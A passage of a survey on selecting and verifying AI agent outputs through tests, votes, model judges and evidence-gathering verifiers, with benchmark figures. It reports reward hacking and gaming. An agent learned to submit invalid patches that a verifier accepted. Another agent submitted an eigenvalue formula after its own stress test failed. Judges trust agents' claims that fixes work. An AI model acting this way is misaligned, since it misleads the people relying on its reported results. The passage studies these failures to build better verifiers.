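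When Jain and colleagues trained a judge on patches alone, without the record of the run, its accuracy as a selector fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. Only the patch determines whether the issue is solved, so the judge that had the record must have been using clues from the agent's own commentary. In one failed run that this judge accepted, its attention was highest on passages where the agent said that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked.

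Additional tests were also a better use of computation than additional patches. In one comparison, increasing the coding agent's runs from 16 to 21 raised accuracy from 47.6% to 48.4%. Five extra runs of the testing agent, which usually take much less computation, raised it to 49.3%.

Newer models have since exceeded all these scores. According to Salesforce's *TEX*, a company blog post, the best result on the benchmark at the end of 2025 was 74.4%, and GPT-5.4 nano, the small model discussed earlier, solves 67.0% in a single run. The relative value of tests and the judge may also have changed, because stronger models probably write better tests, but their wrong patches may be harder to tell from right ones.

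### Tests that do not distinguish, and tests that mislead

R2E-Gym also examined why test-based selection stops improving. Jain and colleagues call a test *distinguishing* if the best result among the right candidates differs from the best result among the wrong ones. For most of the issues they examined, fewer than 20% of the generated tests were distinguishing. Many of the others passed on the original code, so they had not reproduced the bug. Many more failed even on the correct fix, mainly because the tests contained errors.

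Under this strict definition, a test that rejects nineteen of twenty wrong patches and none of the right ones doesn't count as distinguishing. The low figure therefore means that few tests separate the right patches from the most convincing wrong ones, which is what the final choice depends on. The other tests can still be useful for eliminating weaker candidates.

A *toxic* test can make selection worse because a wrong patch passes it and the right patches fail it. The term comes from CodeT, which counted a test as toxic if some generated solution passed it but the reference solution failed it. Jain and colleagues found that toxic tests are rare overall but make up as many as 10% of the tests for some issues.

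A made-up example shows how a single toxic test can reverse a ranking. A function should return the number of pages needed to display a list, but it crashes whenever the last page is partly full. The right patch rounds the number of pages up, and the wrong one rounds it down.

| Test | Expected result | Right patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten items, five per page | 2 | pass | pass |
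| 2. No items | 0 | pass | pass |
| 3. Eleven items, five per page | 3 | pass | fail |
| 3, toxic version | 2 | fail | pass |
| **Passed, with test 3 correct** | | **3** | **2** |
| **Passed, with test 3 toxic** | | **2** | **3** |

Running the toxic test on the original code would not reveal that the test is wrong, because the original crashes on eleven items and the test therefore fails, as a good reproduction test should. Extra tests help only if most of them are right about the disputed case. A model that wrongly rounds page counts down in its patch may make the same mistake in several tests, which would then support the patch, much as in CodeT's sorting problem.

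The judge in R2E-Gym gives some protection, because a patch it ranks outside the top n cannot be chosen, however many tests it passes. Jain and colleagues suggest that this is why limiting the choice to the top n raised accuracy from 49.8% to 51.0%, although the difference is only six issues.

### TEX: running every test on every patch

When an agent's patch fails the agent's own test, the agent can't tell whether the patch or the test is wrong. Comparing its work with that of other agents can help. In *TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), four agents based on Claude Sonnet 4 worked on each issue in parallel. Each agent wrote a test and a patch, and the system ran every test on every patch, producing a 4 × 4 table of passes and failures.

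Each agent then saw the results of running its test on every patch and every test on its patch. A test that every patch fails may be too strict, and a patch that fails most of the tests probably does not fix the bug. The agents revised their work and repeated the exchange, for three rounds in total. They never read each other's reasoning, which can run to more than 100,000 tokens per agent.

The main benchmark for TEX was SWT-Bench Verified, where the task is to write a test that reproduces an issue, not to fix the issue. The system discards tests that pass on the unmodified code, then picks the one that passes on the most patches. Gokul and colleagues also evaluated the patches on the corresponding 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

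| Task | Stage | One of four, picked at random | Oracle choice of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | Before feedback | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Writing tests | After three rounds | 84.4% | 89.2% |
| Fixing bugs | Before feedback | 57.8% | 68.4% |
| Fixing bugs | After three rounds | 59.8% | 67.9% |

For test writing, selection then raised the result from 84.4% to 86.4%. Feedback contributed 7.0 of the 9 points gained, and selection the other 2.0. The oracle figures barely changed, which suggests that feedback mostly helped weaker candidates catch up with the best ones and rarely solved issues that all four agents had failed.

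The gain in bug fixing was much smaller, about nine issues, and all the figures come from a single run of the experiment. Gokul and colleagues estimate that the method costs twelve times as much as running one agent. They also tested agents that used the same amount of computation but worked only from their own results. Those agents reached 63.1% after three rounds, compared with 66.7% for agents that shared results, but this comparison used only 42 issues. If all four agents overlook the same kind of bug, it won't show up in the table of results.

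*EGSS* (2026) describes agents that test their own patches and still accept wrong ones. To address this, it gathers the tests from all the finished runs on an issue into one suite and uses that suite to choose a patch.

### SWE-World: predicting the test report

All these methods need a working copy of the project with the right versions of its dependencies, which can be difficult to build. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces execution with a model trained on records of real test runs. The model reads a patch and the test code, reasons through what would happen, and writes a test report followed by a verdict of 0 or 1.

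In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter agent made eight runs per issue, the model gave three verdicts on each patch, and the patch with the highest average verdict was selected. This raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% with one run to 68.2%. Using the R2E-Gym judge on the same candidates gave 59.4%.

That comparison is unfair because the SWE-World model's prompt contains the developers' reference patch and the benchmark's own tests, including those that decide whether an issue counts as solved. The R2E-Gym judge receives neither. A new issue has no reference patch, so the 68.2% doesn't show how well predicted test reports would select patches in ordinary use.

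Even with this help, the model's predictions were often wrong. On a separate set of runs, the 32-billion-parameter version agreed with the real tests 75.4% of the time, and 22% of the patches it accepted were incorrect. In a smaller experiment, reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent using verdicts from a version without this reasoning, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the model accepted.

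Predicting the output of code instead of running it also made an agent less successful. The agent, based on MiniMax-M2.1, solved 68.4% of the issues when its code ran and 60.2% when a companion model with access to the reference patch predicted the output.

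## Selecting a candidate by vote or by a model's judgement

Running candidates to compare them is useful only if there is something to run and a test that can tell success from failure. An agent that searches the web for a fact or handles a customer's complaint often produces neither. Developers can instead choose the most common answer across runs, or have a language model read the runs and pick one. These methods need only the agent's answers or the written record of its runs. Developers also use them for code, often together with tests.

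### Majority voting

Voting works only if the system can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for code patches. For free-text answers, Li and colleagues gave the full list to a model, which grouped answers with the same meaning and returned one from the largest group. Matching makes little sense for long reports.

Voting also fails when a wrong answer is the most common one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each run gives the right one with probability 0.6. A vote among five runs is right 68% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the vote is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single run, and adding more runs lowers the accuracy further.

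The right answer can win a vote without an absolute majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. If an agent is right in 30% of its runs and no wrong answer turns up in more than 10% of them, a large vote will nearly always select the right answer. As the number of votes grows, the success rate on each task moves towards either 100% or 0%. A benchmark average can therefore rise while the agent stops solving tasks that it used to solve occasionally. The shared mistakes described earlier make a wrong answer more likely to win, because runs that fail for the same reason tend to give the same wrong answer.

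Li and colleagues tested voting on General AgentBench, their collection of 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks. The tasks cover web search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and tool use such as customer service. The agent has all 301 tools available on every task and must work out which ones are relevant. Averaged over five models, voting among four runs raised accuracy in search from 19.1% to 25.1%. Choosing a correct run whenever there was one would have raised it to 29.7%, so voting achieved 57% of the possible gain. In reasoning, voting raised accuracy from 38.0% to 50.1%, which was 58% of the possible gain, as at least one run was correct on 58.7% of tasks.

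The study also gives voting figures for coding and tool use, but the methods behind them can't be used in practice. For coding, Li and colleagues checked every run against the benchmark's hidden tests and counted the task as solved if most runs passed. That procedure requires access to the hidden tests, and it never picks a candidate to deliver.

### Scores, comparisons and trained scoring models

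The simplest way to use a judging model is to show it one run at a time, ask for a score (from 1 to 5, for example), and deliver the run with the highest score. This takes only one judgement per run, but a coarse scale produces many ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* measured this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of command-line runs, one successful and one failed, and found ties in 27% of the pairs.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two runs together and decides which is better. This is often easier because the judge can focus on where the runs differ. But n candidates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and models tend to favour a run because of its position in the prompt.

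Another version keeps the winner of each comparison and compares it with the next candidate, which reduces the number of comparisons to n − 1 for n candidates. But a single wrong judgement against a correct run eliminates it. Suppose one of four runs is correct and the judge gets each comparison right 75% of the time, independently. If the order is random, the correct run wins only 54% of the time.

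Comparing candidates in pairs seems to work better than scoring them separately, when there is enough compute for the extra judgements. In one set of experiments in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, single attempts solved 23.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite. Scoring the candidates separately raised this to 29.7%, and an existing pairwise method that used three times as many judgements reached 31.0%. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, the three figures were 52.0%, 63.5% and 73.3%.

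Developers can also train a scoring model on runs labelled as successes or failures, as Jain and colleagues did for the judge in R2E-Gym. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a larger scorer of the same type. Using it to choose among 32 runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%.

The scorer has to be able to read the whole run. In an experiment by Shum and colleagues, raising the scorer's limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased the share of runs it could score from 12.5% to 100%, and the result of selection rose from 67.4% to 74.4%. Scorers trained on fewer than about 5,000 runs could choose worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single wrong run with an undeservedly high score can be selected over all the others.

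### LLM-as-a-Verifier: expected scores and a tournament

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* describes a method that needs no training and tries to extract more information from each judgement. It works as follows:

1. The judge reads the task, one criterion and the records of two runs, and rates each run on a scale of 20 levels. The levels are letters, so each is a single token.
2. The software ignores which letter the judge writes. It reads the probability that the model gave to each of the 20 letters and calculates the average score that these probabilities imply.
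3. The judge repeats this eight times for each of three criteria: whether the run meets every requirement of the task, whether the final output matches what the task expects, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. The software averages the 24 results.
4. The software turns the difference between the two averages into a probability that one run is better than the other.
5. A tournament determines which pairs the judge compares. The system delivers the run with the highest average probability of winning.

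The score of a run is

R = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) · φ(v_g),

where C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repetitions, p(v_g) is the probability of the letter v_g in one scoring, and φ(v_g) is the number that the letter stands for. The sums run over criteria, repetitions and letters.

The averaging in step 2 helps because it can separate runs that would otherwise tie. For example, on a five-point scale, a judge might give run A a 90% probability of a 5 and a 10% probability of a 4, and run B probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the judge outputs only the most probable score, both runs get a 5. Averaging gives expected scores of 4.9 for A and 4.6 for B, so A is selected.

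#### A pair of runs that looked equally good

One pair of runs in the study came from a task to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed run, the agent gave up on the original query after five minutes, ran it on a copy of the database with added indexes, and used that output for the comparison. This was unsound because rows that tie in the sort order can come out in a different order on an indexed copy.

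The judge's output mentioned the problem, but in mild terms. Over 100 repetitions, its written scores from 1 to 5 were higher for the successful run 12 times and tied 88 times. Expected scores on the same scale were higher for the successful run 69 times and for the failed run 31 times. With 20 levels instead of five, the split was 77 to 23. Breaking the ties in the written scores by coin toss would have selected the successful run about 56 times in total, so the expected scores contained extra information about this pair.

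Some companies don't reveal token probabilities for their best models, so another experiment had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair and Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the analysis into expected scores. This ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, against 74.9% for the whole-number scores that GPT-5.5 wrote itself. But the written scores tied on 10.9% of pairs, and each tie counted as a failure. Breaking those ties at random would have raised the 74.9% to about 80.4%, so the expected scores did no better than that in this experiment.

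#### Repetition, criteria and the tournament

The judge ranked 74.7% of pairs correctly with one scoring and 77.5% with sixteen. Repetition averages out random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Using each of the three criteria alone gave accuracies from 75.2% to 76.4%, and combining them gave 78.3%. These tests used 200 sampled runs, so differences of one or two points are uncertain.

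The tournament reduces the number of comparisons. It first places the n candidates in a random circle and compares each with its neighbours, which takes n comparisons. Every candidate appears once in each position in the prompt, so a preference for one position tends to cancel out. The k candidates that do best become *pivots*. The judge then compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with each other. The total is at most

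n + k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2.

With 20 candidates and five pivots, this is 20 + 75 + 10 = 105 comparisons, against 190 for comparing every possible pair. The true number is slightly lower because the software skips pairs it has already compared.

In a test with 20 runs of each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a single run succeeded 52.6% of the time. The tournament with five pivots reached 66.3%. Comparing every pair reached 67.4%, a difference of one task, with about twice as many comparisons. Five candidates form only ten pairs, so the tournament saves few comparisons when there are that few candidates.

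#### Results

| Benchmark | Candidates | Single run | After selection | Oracle | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five runs of GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One run from each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5, was the judge in both experiments. The improvement on Terminal-Bench is about three tasks out of a possible eight, so one task more or less would change that share considerably.

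The SWE-bench gain is smaller when measured against the best single model. The 76.1% is the average of three models, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% by itself. A developer already using that model would gain 1.4 points, or seven issues out of 500, by adding two other models and a judge.

The method also helped outside programming. On MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records, choosing among five runs of Claude Opus 4.8 raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%.

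### Agent-as-a-Verifier: collecting evidence before the verdict

A judge that only reads the record of a run depends on what the agent happened to record. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system that instead inspects the files the agent left behind and runs its own checks on them. It gives the work to several instances of a model, each with a narrow role:

1. An extractor reads the task and the run and lists the claims on which the result depends, such as "the output file contains the fifth-ranked document". It notes which claims rest on others.
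2. A compiler turns each claim into a list of required checks. For the final result, it works from the task description and information about the files as they were before the run. It sees nothing that the agent wrote, so an agent can't make the task easier by redefining it as "the provided tests pass".
3. A critic looks for faults in each list. It tries to describe a wrong result that would pass every check, or a correct one that would fail.
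4. For each check, one instance proposes a procedure, another carries it out, and a third reviews whether the evidence is sufficient.
5. Ordinary software, not a model, combines the results into a verdict: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted, from best to worst.

Several rules make the verdict cautious. A crash or timeout never counts as evidence of success. The system can refute a result only with conclusive evidence, and it leaves the result unverified if the only support is the agent's own record. A verdict of "supported" means every check succeeded but some of the evidence was limited. The verdict is not a proof, because a model decides what the task requires and whether each check is suitable.

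#### How the score counts ties

For the main experiment, Sun and colleagues used a public set of 445 runs, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They replayed each run's commands to recreate its files. All five runs had passed on 50 tasks and all five had failed on 3, so the choice of run could affect the result only on the other 36.

| Selector | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with mixed results |
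|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, written scores from GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, token probabilities from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier with GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Oracle | 86 | 36 |

When both systems used GPT-5.6 Luna, the evidence-based system beat the score-based one by six tasks. But GPT-5.6 Luna did not provide token probabilities, so the score-based system ran without its central feature. Against a version that had token probabilities and used a different judge, the evidence-based system led by only about two tasks.

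The scoring rule may account for some or all of that lead. It credits a task if any of the runs tied for first place passes. Suppose five runs tie and two of them are correct. A system that had to pick one at random would succeed 40% of the time, but the rule counts the task as a full success. A verifier that gave every run the same verdict would get credit for all 86 solvable tasks.

Two verified runs always tie, even if one of them is wrong, because a run is verified only if it passes all the required checks on its final result, which leaves nothing for the tie-break to compare. The rival method's continuous scores should seldom tie exactly, so the rule helps it much less. The 80 tasks are an upper limit on what the system would have delivered. The figure to compare with 74 and 78 is the average after breaking ties at random.

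Sun and colleagues argue that the score-based method struggles because its scores are so close together: 139 of 180 lay between 0.45 and 0.55. Part of this closeness comes from the formula. The method rescales R to lie between 0 and 1 and calculates the probability that run i beats run j as

1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j))).

Differences in R can only produce win probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, so the averages will be close to 0.5 even when the judge rates one candidate clearly better. Close scores aren't a fault in themselves, because only their order determines the winner, but they make the choice sensitive to noise when the judge is uncertain.

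The six failures in the mixed group show the limits of collecting evidence. In two, the system checked a wrong result against data the agent had produced, so the check was circular. In two others, it rejected the only passing run because it read a requirement too literally. One of these runs had imported Python's standard `sys` module when the task mentioned only three other libraries. In the last two, the sandbox couldn't run the decisive checks.

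When Sun and colleagues repeated some cases with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, it corrected several errors in how the system had gathered evidence, but it still accepted one of the circular checks and rejected the run that imported `sys`.

#### Checking while the agent works

The same system can check an agent's claims during a single run. If a check refutes a claim, the agent receives the counterexample and can correct its work. Although this provides feedback on one attempt rather than selecting among several, it still tests whether the verdicts are useful.

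| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without checks | Solved with checks | Solved only with checks | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (finding software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

In one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer was the same wrong value with and without the system. This value differed from the correct one by about 10^−15, too little for ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The verifier used algebra to show it was wrong, and the agent then found the correct answer.

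Each agent attempted each task only once, and none of the three results is conclusive alone. Together they are more convincing, because 30 tasks succeeded only with the checks and 9 only without them. However, the checks made runs take about ten times as long, and on two of the benchmarks the system sent the agent back to work if it tried to stop without a verdict. The plain agent was never sent back, so some of the gain may come from extra work rather than the quality of the checks.

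#### The eigenvalue case

In one Terminal-Bench task, the system correctly rejected a program that the benchmark had accepted. The task was to write a fast function that finds the dominant eigenvalue of a small matrix, the one with the largest magnitude, and its eigenvector. An eigenvalue λ of a matrix A and its eigenvector v satisfy Av = λv, and the task required the two sides to agree within NumPy's standard tolerance.

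To save time, the agent wrote a special formula for 2 × 2 matrices. If the matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and b is not zero, the program returns v = (b, λ − a). This is correct in exact arithmetic, but floating-point arithmetic stores only about 16 significant digits, so the formula can fail when λ is very close to a.

The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found a failure at approximately

a = b = −5.4 × 10^23, c = −0.53, d = 0.93.

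The true eigenvalue differs from a by less than 1, but stored numbers of this size are about 67 million apart. The computed λ therefore equals a exactly, and λ − a is 0. After scaling to length 1, the program returns v = (−1, 0). Av is about (5.4 × 10^23, 0.53), while λv is about (5.4 × 10^23, 0). The second components differ, so the program breaks the stated requirement. An equivalent formula, v = (λ − d, c), works on the same matrix.

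The benchmark missed the error because its two correctness tests used the same random seed and so checked only one matrix of each size. Its speed test used 100 more matrices of each size but did not check the outputs.

Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking. The agent's behavior supports that term, because it ran its own stress test, saw a 2 × 2 matrix fail, and submitted the formula anyway. The formula alone looks more like an ordinary numerical mistake. The case also shows a problem with the 80 out of 89 figure. The benchmark counts this program as correct, so a verifier that rightly rejects it gets no credit and can lose a point.

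### General AgentBench: when judges recover little

Li and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about using models as judges. In their experiments, going from one run to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct run by about half on average, but raised accuracy after selection much less. The table averages the results of five models. Each model compared its own runs in pairs, and the winner of each comparison was then compared with the next candidate.

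| Domain | Single run | Pairwise choice from four | At least one of four correct | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 24.2% | 29.7% | 49% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 64% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 42.7% | 58.7% | 23% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 52.2% | 66.4% | 0% |

Simple voting did better than pairwise choice in search and much better in reasoning. In tool use, pairwise choice was no better than picking a run at random, and for some models it was worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell from 52.7% with one run to 44.0% with four. When Li and colleagues extended the coding and tool-use experiments to 16 runs with two of the models, some tasks still had a correct run that was not selected.

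The study also has models judge each of their runs as correct or wrong, and reports self-choice, which measures only whether they approve the runs that really are correct. A model that approved everything would therefore get a perfect result, equal to coverage. Self-choice in coding averages 27.5%, close to the ceiling of 30.0%, but it doesn't measure whether the models would also approve wrong runs.

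When GPT-5, a stronger model, judged the other models' runs, scores were lower in most cases than when those models chose among their own runs. With one run per task, GPT-5 approved about 86% of the correct coding runs but only about a third of the correct search runs. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5 had to approve that single run. The other models' scores with one run equal pass@1 for all five models in all four domains, which suggests that they didn't have to approve it.

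### Judging the same model's work or another's

Li and colleagues suggest that models judge their own work better because they are familiar with how it was produced. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). They tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. The models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families.

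The study measures the benefit of a judge by its *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = precision − accuracy of the generator.

A judge's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are right. A system's accuracy approaches this figure if it keeps generating answers until the judge accepts one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Precision is then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%, a gain of 22 points over the model alone. If the judge instead accepts 70% of the wrong answers, precision is 66%, a gain of only 6 points.

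Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from another family. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar two models' solutions were in content, the more wrong answers the judge accepted.

Part of the explanation may be that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so another check by the same model would catch few additional errors. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

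The two studies can be reconciled if familiarity makes a model more willing to accept its own solutions, whether right or wrong. Self-choice counts only correct runs, so a judge that approves readily scores well on it. The same tendency would lead to a poor score on verifier gain. The evidence from Lu and colleagues is more relevant to selection because it includes wrong answers.

A judge from another model family is a sensible default, but its advantage is less certain on agent tasks, because the evidence for it comes from single answers rather than long agent runs. Sun and colleagues quote results in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged its own runs and still ranked a passing run first on about 28 of the 36 tasks that had both passing and failing runs. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models share more mistakes, which is another reason not to assume that any two families are independent.

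### Why the studies disagree

On coding, the two studies differ mostly in emphasis. The pairwise judges in General AgentBench recovered 64% of the possible gain, a larger share than *LLM-as-a-Verifier* recovered on either of its coding benchmarks. Li and colleagues emphasize the gain that selection missed, while *LLM-as-a-Verifier* emphasizes the improvement over a single run.

The simpler method may have recovered more because it was choosing among a weaker agent's runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a judge in both studies, recovered 67% of the possible gain among its own coding runs, but 38% among those of GPT-5.5, even with the more elaborate scoring. A weak agent often fails in obvious ways, such as leaving a program that crashes, while a strong agent's failed runs are more likely to look finished. Both figures come from a small number of tasks, so this is only a plausible explanation.

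The kind of task seems to matter more. A command-line run usually contains program output that a judge can inspect. In a customer-service task, the record may show that the agent changed a booking, but the judge must work out from the company's rules whether it should have. In General AgentBench's reasoning tasks, the agent must find a few facts in very long documents, and a judge can't confirm the answer without finding them again. Lu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with single answers. Judges helped most with logic and mathematics, where checking can be easier than solving, and least with factual questions, where a judge needs the same knowledge as the model that answered.

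The procedures also differ. Li and colleagues let one comparison eliminate a run, whereas *LLM-as-a-Verifier* averages 24 scorings per pair and lets a run recover from a bad result. Sun and colleagues add evidence that isn't in the record. Because the models, tasks and procedures all differ between the studies, we can't tell how much each contributes. Applying the tournament to the tool-use runs from General AgentBench would directly test whether better scoring helps where simple comparisons recovered nothing.

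## How wrong acceptances limit the gain

In many systems, the agent keeps trying until a candidate passes the tests, and the system delivers that candidate without ranking it against others. With perfect tests, this would eventually solve every task that the agent has any chance of solving. But real tests sometimes accept a wrong candidate (a *false positive*), and every extra try is another opportunity for that to happen.

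### The chance that an accepted candidate is correct

Three numbers matter on a given task:

- p, the probability that one try produces a correct candidate
- t, the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts
- f, the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts

A try produces a correct candidate that the verifier accepts with probability pt, and a wrong one that it accepts with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted candidate is correct is therefore

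pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Lu and colleagues measured this precision for judging models. The table shows it for 1,000 tries with a verifier that looks quite good (t = 0.95 and f = 0.05).

| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.02 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates accepted | 285 of 300 | 19 of 20 | none |
| Wrong candidates accepted | 35 of 700 | 49 of 980 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Share of accepted candidates that are correct | 89% | 28% | 0% |

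At p = 0.02, the verifier still rejects 95% of the wrong candidates, but there are so many of them that they make up most of what it accepts.

Allowing more tries makes it more likely that some candidate passes, but it doesn't raise the 89% or the 28%. Each try has the same probabilities, so a candidate that passes on the fiftieth try is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. With p = 0.02, a single try delivers a correct result 1.9% of the time and a wrong one 4.9% of the time. With up to 50 tries, these figures rise to 27% and 70%. If the agent cannot solve the task, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

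Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by t/f, which is 19 here. For 90% of accepted candidates to be correct when p = 0.02, the ratio would have to be 441, so a verifier with t = 0.95 could accept only about one wrong candidate in 460. Much weaker verifiers help less. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) tests artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If they accepted every correct program, they would raise a 30% success rate to 36%, 46% or 63%, respectively. If f is higher than t, as it can be when toxic tests favour a wrong patch, accepted candidates are correct less often than unfiltered ones.

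The 92% figure assumes that the verifier has a 5% chance of accepting each wrong candidate on that task. If a test suite instead accepted every wrong candidate on one task in twenty and none on the rest, its average across tasks would also be 5%, but 50 tries would lead to a wrong acceptance on only 5% of the unsolvable tasks. Real test suites probably fall between these two cases, because a missing test lets through every candidate that makes the same mistake.

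Older program-repair tools, which searched large numbers of possible code changes, are an example of a case where p is very small. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two such tools, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Searching a wider range of patches led to fewer correct repairs when the tools stopped at an early passing patch.

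### Why the best number of tries can be small

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured false positives in code written by models that are now obsolete. They used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP. Both have a small set of original tests and a much larger extended set. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and at least 50 per MBPP problem.

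The lower a model's accuracy on a single try, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the extended tests. The formula predicts part of this, because a lower p means lower precision even if t and f stay the same. Problems with poor tests accounted for much of the effect. For example, one problem required a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program that converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

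Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct delivery a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Delivering nothing counted as 0, and computation carried no penalty. For every limit from 1 to 200 tries, they calculated the average reward over 1,000 random orderings of the programs. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. The best limit was often much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, especially at low penalties, which the researchers could not explain.

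A limit helps because tasks differ, even though every try on a given task has the same chance of success. In a made-up set of 100 tasks, the agent solves each of 70 tasks with probability 0.6 per try and can never solve the other 30. The verifier again has t = 0.95 and f = 0.05.

| Tries allowed | Correct deliveries | Wrong deliveries | Nothing delivered | Net value if a wrong delivery costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
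| 1 | 39.9 | 2.9 | 57.2 | 28 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 6.5 | 30.5 | 37 |
| 5 | 66.8 | 9.1 | 24.0 | 30 |
| 50 | 67.6 | 30.1 | 2.3 | −53 |

The agent solves nearly all of the solvable tasks within five tries. After that, almost every new acceptance comes from a task that it cannot solve. Going from five tries to fifty adds less than one correct delivery and 21 wrong ones. The extra tries still look worthwhile if wrong deliveries carry no penalty, as in a benchmark that reports only the share of tasks solved.

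In these experiments, people had written the original tests, and the tests did not reject any correct programs. Tests written by a model may be worse. Wu and colleagues used model-written tests on 449 repository issues. Of the initial patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed these tests, 50 of 229 (22%) failed the benchmark's own tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) did. When the models revised their patches using the test results, the number of passing patches rose by 22 for each model, but the number of wrong patches among them rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. As in the made-up example, the later acceptances were less trustworthy than the early ones.

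### Can a weak model catch up with a strong one?

Stroebl and colleagues argue that a weak model often cannot match a strong one, however many tries it gets. The argument has three premises:

1. More tries do not change the probability that an accepted candidate is correct, so the weak model's accuracy can never exceed that probability.
2. With imperfect tests, the probability is well below 100% for a weak model.
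3. A sufficiently strong model is correct more often than that on a single try.

If all three premises hold, the weak model cannot match a single try by the strong one, however many candidates it generates. Premise 1 is true for a system that delivers the first accepted candidate, but a system could instead compare the accepted candidates, as CodeT does. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. On HumanEval, several models had a limit below GPT-4o's single-try accuracy.

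The main objection to this argument is that it holds the verifier fixed. Suppose the weak model has p = 0.3. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, 89% of its accepted candidates are correct. That is better than a strong model that is correct on 80% of single tries, but worse than one that is correct on 95%. Better tests that reduce f to 0.02 raise the 89% to just over 95%, enough to match the stronger of the two. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every model the same verifier.

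This reply works only if the strong model runs without the better tests. If it uses them too, and t and f are the same for both models, its accepted candidates are correct 99.9% of the time. In practice, the choice therefore depends on whether a weak model with a good verifier is cheaper than a strong model that needs less checking.

Building a better verifier can also be as hard as solving the task. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, so that a proof tool can check a model of the changed code on every permitted input, not only on a few examples. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the issues without a specification. When it wrote its own specification and checked its code against it, it solved 83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the proof tool. Given a correct specification, it solved 94.0% to 96.2%.

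Some of that gain came from information in the specification about which functions to change, so the gain doesn't measure the value of checking alone. In a separate test, Claude wrote its own specifications from the issue and the repository, and a panel of auditing models approved only 56% of them. The rejected specifications usually covered only part of the required behaviour, which left the rest unchecked.

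### Choosing how strict to be

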